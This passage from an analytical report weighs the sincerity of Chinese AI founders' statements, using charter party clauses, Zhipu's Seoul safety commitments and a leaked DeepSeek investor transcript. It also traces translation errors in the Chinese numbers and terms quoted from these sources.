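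The two researchers used a web crawler to search the disclosures of all 3,446 non-financial companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen for amendments made between 2015 and 2018. They checked the results by hand and recorded which of the ten provisions each company had adopted. They sorted the provisions into three groups: symbolic, decision-making and personnel. Symbolic provisions express allegiance to the party or recognise a party committee that usually exists already. Decision-making provisions require the board or managers to consult that committee first, and personnel provisions give the party a role in appointing and supervising executives. The researchers then used regression models to test which kinds of company were most likely to adopt the provisions.

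About 90% of the state-owned companies had amended their charters as the party required. Among private companies, 143 of 2,438 (5.9%) had done so voluntarily. These companies mostly adopted symbolic provisions, each of which appeared in 92% of their charters on average, compared with 25% for each decision-making provision and 16% for each personnel provision. Still, more than a third of them agreed that the board would consult the party committee before major decisions, which could give the party real influence over the company.

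Private companies with political connections were more likely to adopt party clauses voluntarily. The study counts a company as connected if its chief executive or any director had held a government or party post above a certain rank. Connections raised the probability of adoption by nearly three percentage points, which is large against an overall rate of 5.9%. The paper's averages imply that about 8% of connected private companies adopted clauses, compared with about 4% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 2. Roughly half of the private companies were connected, so learning that a company had adopted a clause would move an analyst from about even odds that it was connected to about 2 to 1.

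That is a small change for an act that two-thirds of the voting shares must approve. Lin and Milhaupt call the signal "noisy" partly because connections had only a weak effect on which provisions a company chose. A loyal company and a merely cautious one could therefore adopt much the same charter.

In Lin and Milhaupt's study, 94% of the private companies did not add party clauses to their charters, so the study does not show that nearly every Chinese company proclaims its loyalty. Lin and Milhaupt did not count patriotic phrases in speeches. Such phrases are probably much more common than party clauses, because they need no shareholder vote and commit the company to nothing. If almost every founder uses them in front of officials, whether from conviction or through preference falsification, they reveal very little about any one founder.

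Party clauses in the charters of AI companies would also be better evidence than phrases, though the study's rates can't be applied to them directly. DeepSeek and Moonshot are unlisted, and Zhipu and MiniMax are listed in Hong Kong, which the sample doesn't cover. Political pressure has also grown. In December 2019, a year after the data end, the party leadership called on private companies to set up party committees, so adopting such clauses is less voluntary now than it was in 2017.

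### Zhipu's safety promises abroad

Founders also present themselves to foreign governments, which expect them to talk about safety. In May 2024, Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea. It was the only Chinese company among the 16 that signed there, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

The UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) includes a statement from Zhang Peng that AGI could transform many aspects of life and that it brings "the crucial responsibility of ensuring AI safety". He also called for robust measures to align AI systems with human values. Executives from Google, Amazon and OpenAI made similarly general remarks in the release, and a company that planned to do nothing about safety could have said the same. The statement is slightly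 better evidence of ambition, since Zhang chose to talk about AGI to foreign governments when he could have talked only about safety.

Zhipu's signed commitments went further than Zhang's words. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, published by the UK and Republic of Korea governments (2024), lists Zhipu among the signatories. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the AI summit in France in early 2025. The framework would explain how the company would measure the risks of its most advanced models, including misuse, when a severe risk would be intolerable, and how the company would keep its models below that threshold. If it could not do so, the company promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

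This was a real commitment because it required a document by a set date. But each company could set its own thresholds, with advice from governments and others where appropriate, so a company that set them very high could keep the promise without changing anything. The promise not to deploy matters especially for Zhipu, because it can't recall open weights after releasing them.

Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory, so its decision is more informative than if every Chinese laboratory had signed, though how much more depends on whether the hosts invited the others. As a young company, Zhipu also stood to gain from appearing beside OpenAI and Google in front of foreign governments and customers. If it hoped to reassure Washington, it failed, since the United States restricted exports to Zhipu by name eight months later.

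Zhipu made similar promises at home. The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* lists it among the first signatories, with Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek (translated literally as "DeepQuest" in the English text). The Carnegie Endowment found strong similarities with the Seoul text, including promises to test for severe threats, to be open about what models can and cannot do, and to set up internal structures for security. Zhipu was therefore not making safety promises only to foreigners. The domestic text is weaker evidence about Zhipu in particular, though, because its main competitors signed too.

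The Seoul promise is easier to check than most of the White House commitments that Wang and colleagues scored, because Zhipu promised to publish a document. Failing to publish it would break the promise, however good Zhipu's internal practices were. The British press release and the Carnegie account both predate the deadline, so neither can show whether Zhipu kept the promise. The document would have to identify severe risks and set thresholds for them, so a general statement of principles would not be enough. It might also exist only in Chinese.

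Zhang's later speeches can't settle the matter either. At the Changsha forum he still counted safety governance among the unsolved tasks, but he could have said that whether or not a detailed framework had been published.

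## What founders tell investors

Investors ask founders about costs, rivals and revenue, subjects that magazine interviewers and officials rarely raise. Investors usually have to keep the answers confidential, so outsiders can seldom compare them with the founders' public statements. The main exception is Liang Wenfeng's online meeting with DeepSeek's investors on 20 May 2026, which lasted nearly four hours. An apparent transcript spread across the Chinese internet two months later.

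### Is the transcript genuine?

The transcript is a 42-page PDF that someone produced with speech-recognition software. *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”* (姚, 2026) describes a note in the document that gives the recording's length as about three hours and 44 minutes. According to the note, an AI tidied the text without separating the speakers, and some names and numbers may be wrong. The compilation date is 16 July. 姚 searched Chinese and foreign websites and found neither the audio nor any confirmation from Liang or DeepSeek.

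Shorter versions circulated too. Tencent's news arm published 118 remarks in a new order. Tencent was one of the investors, so its journalists may have had a better source than the PDF, but the company also had an interest in how Liang came across. A Chinese outlet called elsewhere collected 52 remarks from several sources and warned that some of the wording might differ from the original. In *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, Fan and Li (2026) wrote that Bloomberg had not verified the posts.

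The best evidence that the transcript is authentic dates from before the leak. *DeepSeek Financing Story* (Liu, 2026), published on 18 June, described a four-hour online meeting in mid-May at which Liang spoke first and then took questions. Liu quoted him as praising restraint, calling his team very ordinary people and naming the team's stability as the greatest challenge. All of this also appears in the transcript. After the leak, *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026), in the newspaper National Business Daily, reported that an institutional investor in DeepSeek had confirmed the meeting and called the content authentic.

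This evidence supports the gist of Liang's remarks better than their exact wording. A forger could have built a longer document around Liu's quotations, and the anonymous institution may not have checked every page. The accounts also differ in detail. In Liu's version, Liang supposes that AGI makes up 20% of GDP and argues that companies wanting 5% will lose to those wanting 1%. In a Hangzhou newspaper's version, *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻* (林, 2026), he supposes that AI makes up 10% and warns that history will abandon anyone who tries to keep the benefits. Liang may have made the point twice, or someone may have misremembered the figure. 林 also places the meeting during DeepSeek's second funding round, about two months too late.

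One of Liang's figures in the transcript can be roughly checked. He says DeepSeek prices its API, the paid connection through which other companies' software uses its models, so that the servers pay for themselves in ten months. He equates this with a sixfold profit, which makes sense if a server lasts about five years (60 months / 10 = 6). In late August, a month after the leak, The Information reported that the API business had a gross margin of 82.9%, according to 江 (2026), in *DeepSeek被曝冲刺5000亿元估值！年化营收达67亿*. At that margin, each yuan of sales costs 0.171 yuan to provide, so revenue is 1 / 0.171 = 5.8 times cost.

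A forger working in July could not have read the August report, but could have read an analysis that DeepSeek published in early 2025. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) gives that analysis's main figures as $562,027 in theoretical daily revenue and $87,072 in chip rental, a ratio of about 6.5. The match with the later margin therefore adds only a little confidence.

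A recording in Liang's recognisable voice would settle most doubts. It would also help if two people who attended confirmed particular passages from their own notes, or if DeepSeek's accounts later matched figures in the transcript that no outsider could have known in July. A reference to something that happened after 20 May would count heavily against the transcript's authenticity. On current evidence, the meeting and its main themes are very probably real, but any single sentence or number could be wrong.

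### The terms of the first round

DeepSeek closed its first funding round in June, at about 51 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). 金融界's *DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划10月底前完成第二轮融资* (2026) lists who paid what. Liang put in about 20 billion yuan, Tencent 10 billion, and the battery maker CATL and an affiliated fund 5 billion. NetEase, JD.com, Monolith and IDG Capital each contributed about 3 billion. Two smaller investment firms, including Shixiang, which runs Overseas Unicorn, contributed 1.5 billion each. The National AI Industry Investment Fund, a state fund, paid about 0.98 billion.

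Every outside investor except the state fund had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages rather than directly in DeepSeek. These investors have no voting rights, but they get early financial information and priority in later rounds. Liu adds that Liang's most important condition was that investors must not hire away DeepSeek's staff or encourage them to start their own companies. This supports what Liang told the meeting about the stability of his team, because the shares were scarce and he could have asked for something else in return.

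Liang had little need to win his listeners over. According to Liu, DeepSeek had mostly chosen its investors before the meeting and gave each institution two places. 财经's *报道：DeepSeek重启融资，投前估值5000亿元* cites an investor who said that would-be backers had offered more than 100 billion yuan for a round that took 50 billion. Liang was therefore free to be frank, but he also risked almost nothing by telling these people that profits would have to wait, and some of them liked his idealism. One investor told Liu that he treasured every document from the deal and hoped to frame them.

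### The leak and the second round

DeepSeek had started a second funding round by mid-July. On 25 July, Fan and Li reported that the company had told some prospective backers it was suspending the deal, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his remarks to investors. His frustration is weak evidence that the reports were accurate. Invented remarks might have frustrated him just as much, although he could have denied those.

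After a short pause, DeepSeek had resumed talks by early August, according to 财经, seeking 50 billion yuan at a pre-money valuation of about 500 billion, some 43% above the first round. Both sides wanted to keep the deal quiet. The planned signing slipped from late August to October. China Daily's *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the target rose from 50 billion yuan to 80 billion and then to about 100 billion. Gonzalez (2026), in *China’s AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B*, called the result one of the country's largest financing rounds ever.

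The leak may also have delayed DeepSeek's plans to list its shares. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, written in August, reports that Liang was furious and pushed the listing back. If so, preparations soon resumed. In September, the brokerage CITIC Securities was examining the company's books, according to 金融界. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report from October that DeepSeek was speeding up preparations and might list in Shanghai early in 2027.

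Investors could have read that Liang put research before revenue, and they then offered him twice as much money at a higher price. Fast-growing sales partly explain their enthusiasm. Still, Liang's remarks evidently did not prevent him from getting the funding, so they fall short of a costly signal. A founder who secretly planned to maximise profits could have told these investors the same thing and raised just as much.

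Liang held another investor meeting in or shortly before September, where he said that raising revenue was still not a priority. 张 reports in *报道：DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划在10月底前完成第二轮融资* that participants had to accept strict confidentiality terms, but the contents still reached the press in The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*. After what had happened in July, Liang must have known that outsiders might read his words, so an analyst should treat the September remarks as almost public.

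### What Liang said in 2024 and in 2026

The table compares Liang's 2024 interview in Waves with the May 2026 meeting. The 2026 entries draw mainly on the Chinese text in 李 and 温 and in 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), and on the research firm Momentum Works' English selection of questions and answers. "Private" marks points Liang made at the meeting but not in the Waves interview.

| Subject | Waves, July 2024 | Investors, May 2026 | Comparison |
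|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | The destination, perhaps two, five or ten years away | The only main line of work, with continual learning as the next big problem | Same goal. Private: a more detailed route |
| Openness | DeepSeek will not go closed | Even the strongest model will be open | Same promise. Private: how pricing protects it |
| Money | Never the problem; prices slightly above cost | Outside funding; servers pay for themselves in ten months | Changed. Private: the size of the margin |
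| Chips | Export bans are the problem | Computing power equal to about 20,000 H-class Nvidia chips | Same shortage. Private: amounts and sources |
| Gap with the US | Weaker methods may mean using four times the computing power | 12 to 18 months behind, mainly for lack of resources | Changed explanation |
| Applications | Left to others unless needed | By-products of AGI, with coding agents first | Mostly the same. Private: API sales as a fallback |

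Liang still wanted AGI, but his route to it changed. In 2024 he named multimodality as one of DeepSeek's three bets. In the remarks that elsewhere collected, he calls it a component that matters to products, not part of the main line or of intelligence itself. He also rules out work on 3D and video generation. An analyst who checked only his goal would miss this shift, which affects what DeepSeek is likely to build.

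The new priority is continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from experience after training. Liang told investors that nobody in the world had yet found a method that really works. He also said that DeepSeek's next model was meant first to help its own researchers build the following one faster, and second to be useful to customers. Both statements give investors a reason to worry about returns, and the second is specific enough that outsiders can look for signs of it in later models.

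Liang gave investors an argument for openness that he had not given to Waves. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and sell access to them, but he said that such competitors would make no money at DeepSeek's current prices because they could not match its costs. He added that openness would hurt a company that wanted a hundredfold profit, because others could then undercut it. This argument is more useful than the promise itself because it implies that DeepSeek would have less reason to stay open if it came to depend on much higher prices.

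According to 李 and 温, he also said that Zhipu, a competitor, released open models too, but that its openness felt somewhat forced, while openness was DeepSeek's original intention. He would probably have been more polite in a magazine interview. The remark is still poor evidence about Zhipu, since it favored DeepSeek and he made it to people who could invest in either company.

Liang Wenfeng's account of DeepSeek's prices changed more than his account of any other subject. In 2024 he told Waves that DeepSeek charged slightly more than its costs, and in 2026 he called a sixfold profit reasonable. Costs may have fallen faster than prices in between. Even so, a reader who knew only the 2024 remark would badly underestimate how profitable selling access to a finished model had become for DeepSeek.

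Liang also told investors that DeepSeek was not charging as much as it could. He said that demand would hardly change if it doubled its prices, and that staff had cheered when it cut the price of one model to a quarter. Three months later, DeepSeek raised the price of using its models to between 2.3 and 4.5 times the previous level. If its costs had stayed the same, even the smallest of these increases would have raised a sixfold return to nearly fourteenfold.

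The price increase doesn't prove that Liang had been insincere about restraint. According to 江, DeepSeek raised the price of its flagship model for peak hours, when a company short of chips has the most reason to discourage use, and in September it cut the price of its smaller model by about 60%. But the episode shows how much freedom the phrase "reasonable profit" leaves him. He told investors at the later meeting that the increase had not driven customers away, as he had predicted in May.

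DeepSeek's attitude to outside money had changed too. The Information reported in June that Anthropic's Mythos model had "spooked" the company and prompted it to raise funds. If that is right, the statement that money had "never been the problem" may have been honest in 2024, but the cost of keeping up later made it out of date.

The private record is much more specific about chips. According to ChinaTalk's reading of the transcript, Huawei had allocated 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies. Liang reportedly explained that those companies needed Huawei more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He would have had good reason not to tell a magazine this, since it could invite an American investigation. People seldom invent remarks that could hurt them, so if Liang said it, it is probably true. But the remark comes from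 an unconfirmed machine transcription, and it doesn't indicate how many chips he meant or whose rules they broke.

江 reports that Liang told investors at the later meeting that an important task was to use more Chinese chips in training. This was a safer thing to say. Beijing would welcome it whether or not DeepSeek was satisfied with the chips, and by then Liang had reason to expect a leak.

His explanation for the American lead had also shifted. In 2024 he blamed weaker model design and training methods, and said that the world's top 50 researchers might not be in China. In May 2026 he told investors that there was almost no gap in talent and that the difference was in resources. Researchers in China may well have improved in two years, but the new explanation was also convenient, because investors can supply resources more easily than talent.

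But he did not follow this line consistently. In Momentum Works' version, he told one questioner that DeepSeek could not afford as much high-quality data labelling (paying experts to write or check examples for a model to learn from) as American companies. He then told another that the bottleneck was time and that more money would not speed things up. A polished pitch would probably not have contained both answers. The contradiction suggests he was thinking aloud, or that the transcript is unreliable at this point.

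### How well does Liang's self-portrait hold up?

姚 notices that Liang describes his goal as enormous and himself and his company as small. In the May meeting, Liang said DeepSeek had started with few GPUs, the chips used for training. In 凤凰网科技's version, he also said it had no more money and no better staff than others.

Whether the remark about GPUs is accurate depends on when Liang was counting from. He told Yu in 2023 that the chips had accumulated gradually, from a single card to 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and then 10,000. If he was counting from High-Flyer's early years, the start was modest. But by the time DeepSeek began, High-Flyer already had 10,000 A100s, which few start-ups could match. Liang may have been comparing DeepSeek with OpenAI or Google, for which 10,000 chips is a small number, but an investor who heard only "few GPUs" would get the wrong idea of how DeepSeek started.

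Liang also told investors that "the government won't give me a single cent". He was answering a question about whether DeepSeek resembled Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. He said Bell Labs had not needed to make money, but DeepSeek was a company and had to survive. ChinaTalk advises against taking the line literally, because the Communist Party has so much power over a small laboratory. It suggests that Liang wanted to reassure investors that he would manage their money well.

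That reading is convincing, and the funding round supports it. The state fund invested nearly a billion yuan within weeks, and Liu found local state investors behind a fund affiliated with CATL. Because an investment is not a gift, Liang's sentence can be true in the narrow sense that nobody would rescue DeepSeek if it failed, but it is not evidence that DeepSeek had no state money.

ChinaTalk nevertheless argues that Liang is sincere. In its view, he holds specific and very personal beliefs about intelligence, whereas others in his position follow commercial and political trends. It finds his conviction hard to doubt because he has invested so much of his own wealth in DeepSeek.

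The argument from wealth is weaker than it looks. Liang's 20 billion yuan was worth about $3 billion, a serious commitment even for someone whose fortune Bloomberg had previously estimated at $16.7 billion. But it bought him shares in a company whose valuation rose by more than 40% within two months, and it reduced the amount he had to raise from others. A founder who cared only about getting rich, and who expected DeepSeek to succeed, would have wanted those shares too. Keeping the votes is somewhat better evidence of a research agenda, because a founder who wants to spend years on an unsolved problem has more to fear from impatient shareholders, though any founder who likes being in charge would also keep them.

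姚 is more sceptical, though mainly about the readers. Many people's first reaction to the PDF was that it sounded very like Liang, even though they could not hear or see the speaker. 姚 points out that the quotable lines about restraint, ordinary people and giving up sesame seeds for the watermelon further on match what outsiders already imagined. A founder's style can become so familiar that a text written in it seems authentic and sincere before anyone has checked it. 姚 acknowledges that the impression has some factual basis, including earlier reports of what Liang had told investors.

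Part of Liang's description of life at DeepSeek also seems too calm. He told the meeting that staff seldom work overtime, because research needs a relaxed environment. In late July, an investor close to the company told 财经 that DeepSeek was under considerable pressure while training its new model, and the official version of V4 came out about two weeks late, at first only in its smaller form. The two accounts don't contradict each other, since people can work reasonable hours and still be under pressure.

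ChinaTalk seems to be right that Liang is serious about AGI. He described the same goal to a business magazine before he was famous and to investors in private, and both times he gave technical reasons that a mere slogan would not need. His modesty and restraint deserve more doubt, because he risked little by showing them to investors, and the facts about prices and state money are less flattering than his statements.

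### The dangers he did not mention

ChinaTalk noticed that the dangers of AGI never come up in the four-hour meeting. This silence is evidence of indifference only to the extent that a worried founder would have mentioned them. Liang had several opportunities to do so. According to 李 and 温, he talked for the first two and a half hours, so he chose most of the subjects himself. He described a "gradual singularity" in which models would do everything a person can, including develop better models. He also told a questioner that progress might become non-linear once AI speeds up AI research. Someone who feared losing control of such systems would have found it natural to say so there.

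But investors mostly want to hear about returns, and a founder gains little by frightening them. None of the thirteen questions in Momentum Works' selection is about danger. Liang also told the meeting that AGI would arrive step by step, with no critical point, which may be why he saw no need for a warning.

Invented numbers can show roughly how strongly a founder's silence about AGI counts as evidence that he or she isn't worried about it. Suppose that 40% of founders who were seriously worried about AGI would raise the subject in a long private talk to investors, and 5% of the others would. The likelihood ratio for silence is 0.6 / 0.95 = 0.63, which lowers a 50% chance that the founder is worried to about 39%. In a magazine interview, where the reporter chooses the questions and an editor cuts the answers, perhaps only 20% of the worried founders would get the subject into print. If the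 figure for the others stays at 5%, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.95 = 0.84, and the chance falls only to about 46%.

Liang's silence before investors is somewhat stronger evidence than silence in a magazine interview, mainly because he spoke to them for so long. In a short investor call limited to questions about revenue, silence would probably be weaker evidence than in a magazine.

The transcript may also have gaps. National Business Daily counted about 34,000 characters for 224 minutes, or roughly 150 a minute, while Mandarin speakers often exceed 200. The low count isn't suspicious, because Liang speaks slowly, according to Liu, and the AI that tidied the text would have removed repetitions. But a sentence or two about safety could still be missing.

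We can't tell from Liang's silence about safety at the meeting what DeepSeek does about it. The company signed the Chinese industry's safety commitments, and a founder can leave such work to others and not think of it when he talks to investors. But the meeting suggests that safety was not among the reasons Liang gave investors for DeepSeek's choices, even when he explained why it releases its strongest models to everyone.

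### What Zhang Peng and Yan Junjie said around their listings

Shortly before MiniMax listed, when money was at stake, Yan Junjie admitted on a talk show that he was afraid of AI. He was speaking to the general public, not to investors alone, but his remark still shows that a Chinese founder could talk about the dangers just before selling shares. That makes the occasion a slightly weaker explanation for Liang's silence. Yan took a calmer tone in the Global Times after the listing, which also suited a company with new shareholders.

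Zhang Peng of Zhipu sounded almost like Liang's opposite. A month after Zhipu listed, he told business readers that partners wanted more than papers. Three months later, Liang told his investors that products were by-products. Their audiences explain part of the difference. Zhang had more to lose by sounding like a researcher, because Zhipu's shareholders can sell on any trading day, while Liang's had accepted non-voting shares in a company that was not yet listed.

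The companies' revenue figures differ less than their founders' statements do. 张 reports that Zhipu has announced annualised revenue of $1.8 billion, and that MiniMax's rose from $150 million in February to $800 million in August. Liang said that revenue was not a priority for DeepSeek, but he still gave investors a flattering figure of $1 billion. He may mean what he said about priorities, since, according to the same report, more than 70% of DeepSeek's computing power goes to training new models.

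Annualised revenue projects a company's recent sales over a full year. At $1 billion a year, DeepSeek would take in about $83 million a month. The Information had reported in August that its revenue from January to July totalled about $71 million. The $1 billion figure therefore depends on a short period of very fast growth that included the price increase. If DeepSeek lists in Shanghai, it will have to publish accounts and describe its risks in a prospectus, where a misstatement could bring penalties. Analysts could then compare Liang's private figures with audited ones and see which risks DeepSeek acknowledges when it has to disclose them.

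## How translation and paraphrase change what was said

Most foreign readers know these founders only in English, and several people or programs may have handled their words first. Liang's remarks to investors in May 2026 were automatically transcribed, tidied into a cleaner Chinese text, and then summarized and translated. Any of these steps can turn a hedged remark into a promise, or a promise into its opposite, so what looks to an analyst like a broken promise may only be a translator's mistake.

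### "No financing, no listing, no commercialization"

By late July 2026, writers were describing DeepSeek's first funding round as a breach of principle. A 23 July article from the Chinese outlet Guiji Guancha Pro, which Sinocism (2026) gives in Chinese and English, attributes to Liang the principle 不融资、不上市、不商业化, or "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization", and reports that the round broke it. *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* (2026), an English analysis that starts from Tencent's version of the investor meeting, calls the round a reversal of the same position. Neither gives a date or occasion for the slogan.

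Its parts probably come from the 2024 interview. In the Chinese text from Waves (暗涌), Liang's answer about money is 短期内没有融资计划, "no financing plans in the short term". He didn't respond when the interviewer mentioned reports that High-Flyer planned to list DeepSeek separately. In the magazine's introduction, the reporter describes DeepSeek as the only one of China's seven large-model start-ups that had "not fully considered commercialisation" (未全面考虑商业化) and had not even raised money. Someone who combined this description of what DeepSeek had not yet done with Liang's answer, and dropped "in the short term", could easily turn the two into a statement of principle.

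In early 2025, Nover's *DeepSeek says no to outside investment* still included the time limit. It relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Liang was turning investors away, and added "for now" in the headline. Liang was reportedly hesitant to accept money that might stop DeepSeek's models from being open and free.

The part about listing may come from the investor meeting. In the Chinese transcript hosted by the financial site Gelonghui, Liang begins by telling investors that the founding team had not set out to make a certain amount of money or to go public. He was describing the team's original motives, not promising to avoid a listing.

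Liang does not seem to have broken his word on financing. He took outside money nearly two years after saying that he had no plans to do so in the short term, and few people would call two years the short term. He had also talked to possible funders in 2023, which suggests that he had no principle against financing. His practice did change, as Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026) report that DeepSeek had relied entirely on his own resources until the spring of 2026.

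In the 2024 interview, he made no promise about listing. When an investor asked in 2026 how he would balance pure research with public shareholders, he said he thought DeepSeek could manage both.

DeepSeek was already selling access to its models at a small margin in 2024, so "no commercialization" was never an accurate description. Liang told the investors 我们一直在做商业化 ("we have always been commercialising") but explained that commercialisation was not the company's goal.

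On this evidence, Liang changed course on outside money without breaking a promise. Quotation marks in an article written two years later are not enough to show that he stated the full slogan. A dated recording or document in which he did would change the conclusion about financing, and perhaps the one about listing.

The Chinese also helps clarify the second half of the same answer, which Americans cited when arguing about export controls. Liang says that "the problem we face" (我们面临的问题) has never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. English versions differ over whether he was making a lasting claim or describing a current difficulty. The original contains both, since 从来不是 means "has never been" and 面临 means "face".

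Chinese has no definite article and usually does not mark plurals, so 问题 can mean "the problem", "a problem" or "problems". Liang clearly considered chips a greater obstacle than money, but the idea that chips were DeepSeek's main obstacle overall depends partly on the word "the" in the English translation.

### Numbers

Chinese groups large numbers by ten thousand (万) and a hundred million (亿), while English groups them by thousand, million and billion. A translator has to convert every large figure, and misreading 亿 as a billion makes the result ten times too large.

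| Chinese | Literal meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 万 | ten thousand | 10,000 |
| 亿 | hundred million | 100 million |
| 十亿 | ten 亿 | 1 billion |
| 百亿 | hundred 亿 | 10 billion |
| 千亿 | thousand 亿 | 100 billion |
| 万亿 | ten thousand 亿 | 1 trillion |

36Kr's English page on the investor meeting gives DeepSeek's funding as ten times the actual amount. The Chinese figure was 500亿元, or 50 billion yuan. Sinocism's bilingual text has the correct amount, about $7.4 billion, as does The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*. Despite its title, the latter is a selection of questions and answers.

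Even a reader who knows no Chinese could have caught this mistake. Sinocism's text values DeepSeek at about 367.5 billion yuan before the round, so new shares worth 500 billion would have been more than half of the company. The Low Down reports that Liang contributed 40% of the money. In a 500 billion yuan round, that would have been 200 billion yuan, or about $30 billion, nearly twice Bloomberg's earlier estimate of his whole fortune. Another check is in the transcript, where Liang tells investors that DeepSeek could not afford to train the largest models even if it spent all 五百亿, or 50 billion yuan.

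English versions of Yang Zhilin's February 2024 interview with Overseas Unicorn disagree about how much he said AGI would cost. ChinaTalk's version says that full AGI will require "tens of billions of dollars", while another says hundreds of billions. The correct figure probably depends on whether Yang said 百亿 (ten billion) or 千亿 (a hundred billion). A translator can also turn 百亿 into "a hundred billion" by mistaking 亿 (a hundred million) for a billion.

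Yang's own reasoning favours the smaller figure. In both versions, he explains that training has to grow by at least two to three orders of magnitude, which means a hundredfold to a thousandfold. He also puts the cost of training GPT-4 at several tens of millions of dollars. Starting from $50 million, the calculation is:

$50 million × 100 = $5 billion
$50 million × 1,000 = $50 billion

The interviewers suggest about $300 million for the newest models of the time, which gives a range of $30 billion to $300 billion. "Tens of billions" therefore fits either starting point, but "hundreds of billions" fits only the upper part of this second range.

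ChinaTalk's figures are lower than the other version's in Yang's answer but higher in the interviewers' next question, so at least one of the translations is inconsistent. In ChinaTalk's English, the interviewers say that models in 2025 could require tens of billions of dollars and ask whether AGI is a "trillion-dollar gamble", which would be a strange response to someone who had just estimated tens of billions for the whole project. In the other version, they speak of several billion for the next models and a gamble of several hundred billion, which follows naturally from the larger estimate Yang gives in that version.

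"Tens of billions" is somewhat more likely, because it follows from Yang's own explanation, whereas the interviewers may have been exaggerating for effect. But an analyst should check the Chinese characters before relying on either figure, because the difference affects how seriously to take the estimate as a plan. Moonshot, which investors valued at $50 billion in 2026, might raise tens of billions over several years, but it would find it much harder to get hundreds of billions unless its products earned most of the money.

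Multiples cause similar trouble. In 2024 Liang told Waves that there might be a gap of 一倍, literally "one time", between the best Chinese and foreign training methods. In Chinese this means that one quantity is twice as large as the other. Liang then said that Chinese companies needed 两倍, twice the computing power, which confirms this reading. ChinaTalk correctly called it a "twofold gap".

Even an accurate translation can mislead if the speaker gave several numbers and only one is quoted. In a single answer in May 2026, Liang said that China was 12 months behind the United States, then 12 to 18 months, then 6 to 12 months, then two years and finally one to two years. A summary that gives only "12 to 18 months" makes a loose impression look like an estimate. Accounts of what share of GDP he expected AI to take also conflict less than they seem to, because he used 10% as an example early in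 the talk and 20% later, and each outlet quoted a different passage.

### A "not" that isn't in the Chinese

36Kr's English page also has Liang speaking of a "decision not to open source right now", which would have contradicted the promise he made in 2024. The corresponding passage in the Chinese transcript is 开源这个事，其实也是一样的, "open source is actually the same", with no "not" or "right now". Liang had just explained that DeepSeek charged less than it could, and he was presenting open source as another way of giving up some profit to benefit others.

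Other reports agree with the Chinese text. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* relays the state-owned outlet Yicai's reading of a transcript in which Liang tells investors that DeepSeek is likely to keep its most advanced models open. 36Kr was translating Tencent's rearranged version of the remarks, so either Tencent's editors or the translator could have introduced the mistake. The rearrangement may have contributed, because "the same" makes little sense without the preceding discussion of prices.

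The Standard's "likely" also keeps a qualifier that is easy to drop. Liang says 最强的模型可能也是会开源的, "the strongest model will probably also be open source". 可能 can mean anything from "possibly" to "probably", and Liang uses it constantly, often to soften a claim he seems quite sure of. He also says in the next sentence that he sees no advantage in closing the models, so he probably did intend to release the strongest one. But his remark is still weaker than 我们不会闭源, "we will not go closed source", which he told Waves in 2024. Reporting that he promised in 2026 to open even his strongest model would overstate what he said.

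Liang told investors that DeepSeek would not release a weaker model while running a better one itself, and that the model it released was the same as the one it ran. He did not use 可能 ("possibly") here, so this is a clearer commitment than his prediction about the strongest model.

A surprising sentence can be an accurate translation. ChinaTalk reported that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", which few founders would say to a large group of investors. But the transcript has 不合规的卡, which means "noncompliant chips", so any mistake would have to be in the transcription.

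### AGI, open source and a catfish

Liang often uses the English abbreviation AGI when speaking Chinese. "Our destination is AGI" is 我们目的地是 AGI in the original, so the translator did not have to choose an English term. The Chinese term 通用人工智能 is harder to translate. It is the usual equivalent of AGI, and *开放式全球投资作为AGI的治理模式*, the Chinese translation of a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), pairs the two in its abstract. But 通用 also means "general-purpose", so the term could be translated as "general-purpose AI", which in English often refers to chatbots and models that already exist, as it does in European Union law.

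A translator who writes "general-purpose AI" for 通用智能 can make a founder's distant goal sound like a product he already sells. The opposite mistake turns a remark about versatile software into a declaration about AGI. Context usually shows which meaning is right. When Zhang Peng spoke in Changsha of moving towards 通用智能, "general intelligence", he listed unsolved tasks on the way, so he could not have meant existing models. When Liang told investors that DeepSeek should concentrate on 通用的 Agent, he contrasted it with agents for finance or medicine, so he meant an agent that could handle many kinds of work.

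Literal translation can cause a more serious misreading of the investor transcript. An investor asks why DeepSeek wants to solve continual learning before 通用智能. Liang, DeepSeek's founder, replies that working on 通用智能 by hand is tiring, takes a lot of data and labour, and is poor value for money. Translated literally, he seems to be telling his investors that AGI is not worth working on yet.

The speech-recognition software almost certainly misheard 具身智能, "embodied intelligence", meaning AI that acts in the physical world through robots. The two terms end in the same two characters. Earlier in the meeting, Liang had placed embodied intelligence after continual learning and said that doing it first would be exhausting. The answer fits this plan but makes no sense as a statement about AGI, which he calls the company's goal throughout the meeting. A translator could render every word of the transcribed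 answer correctly and still reverse Liang's meaning.

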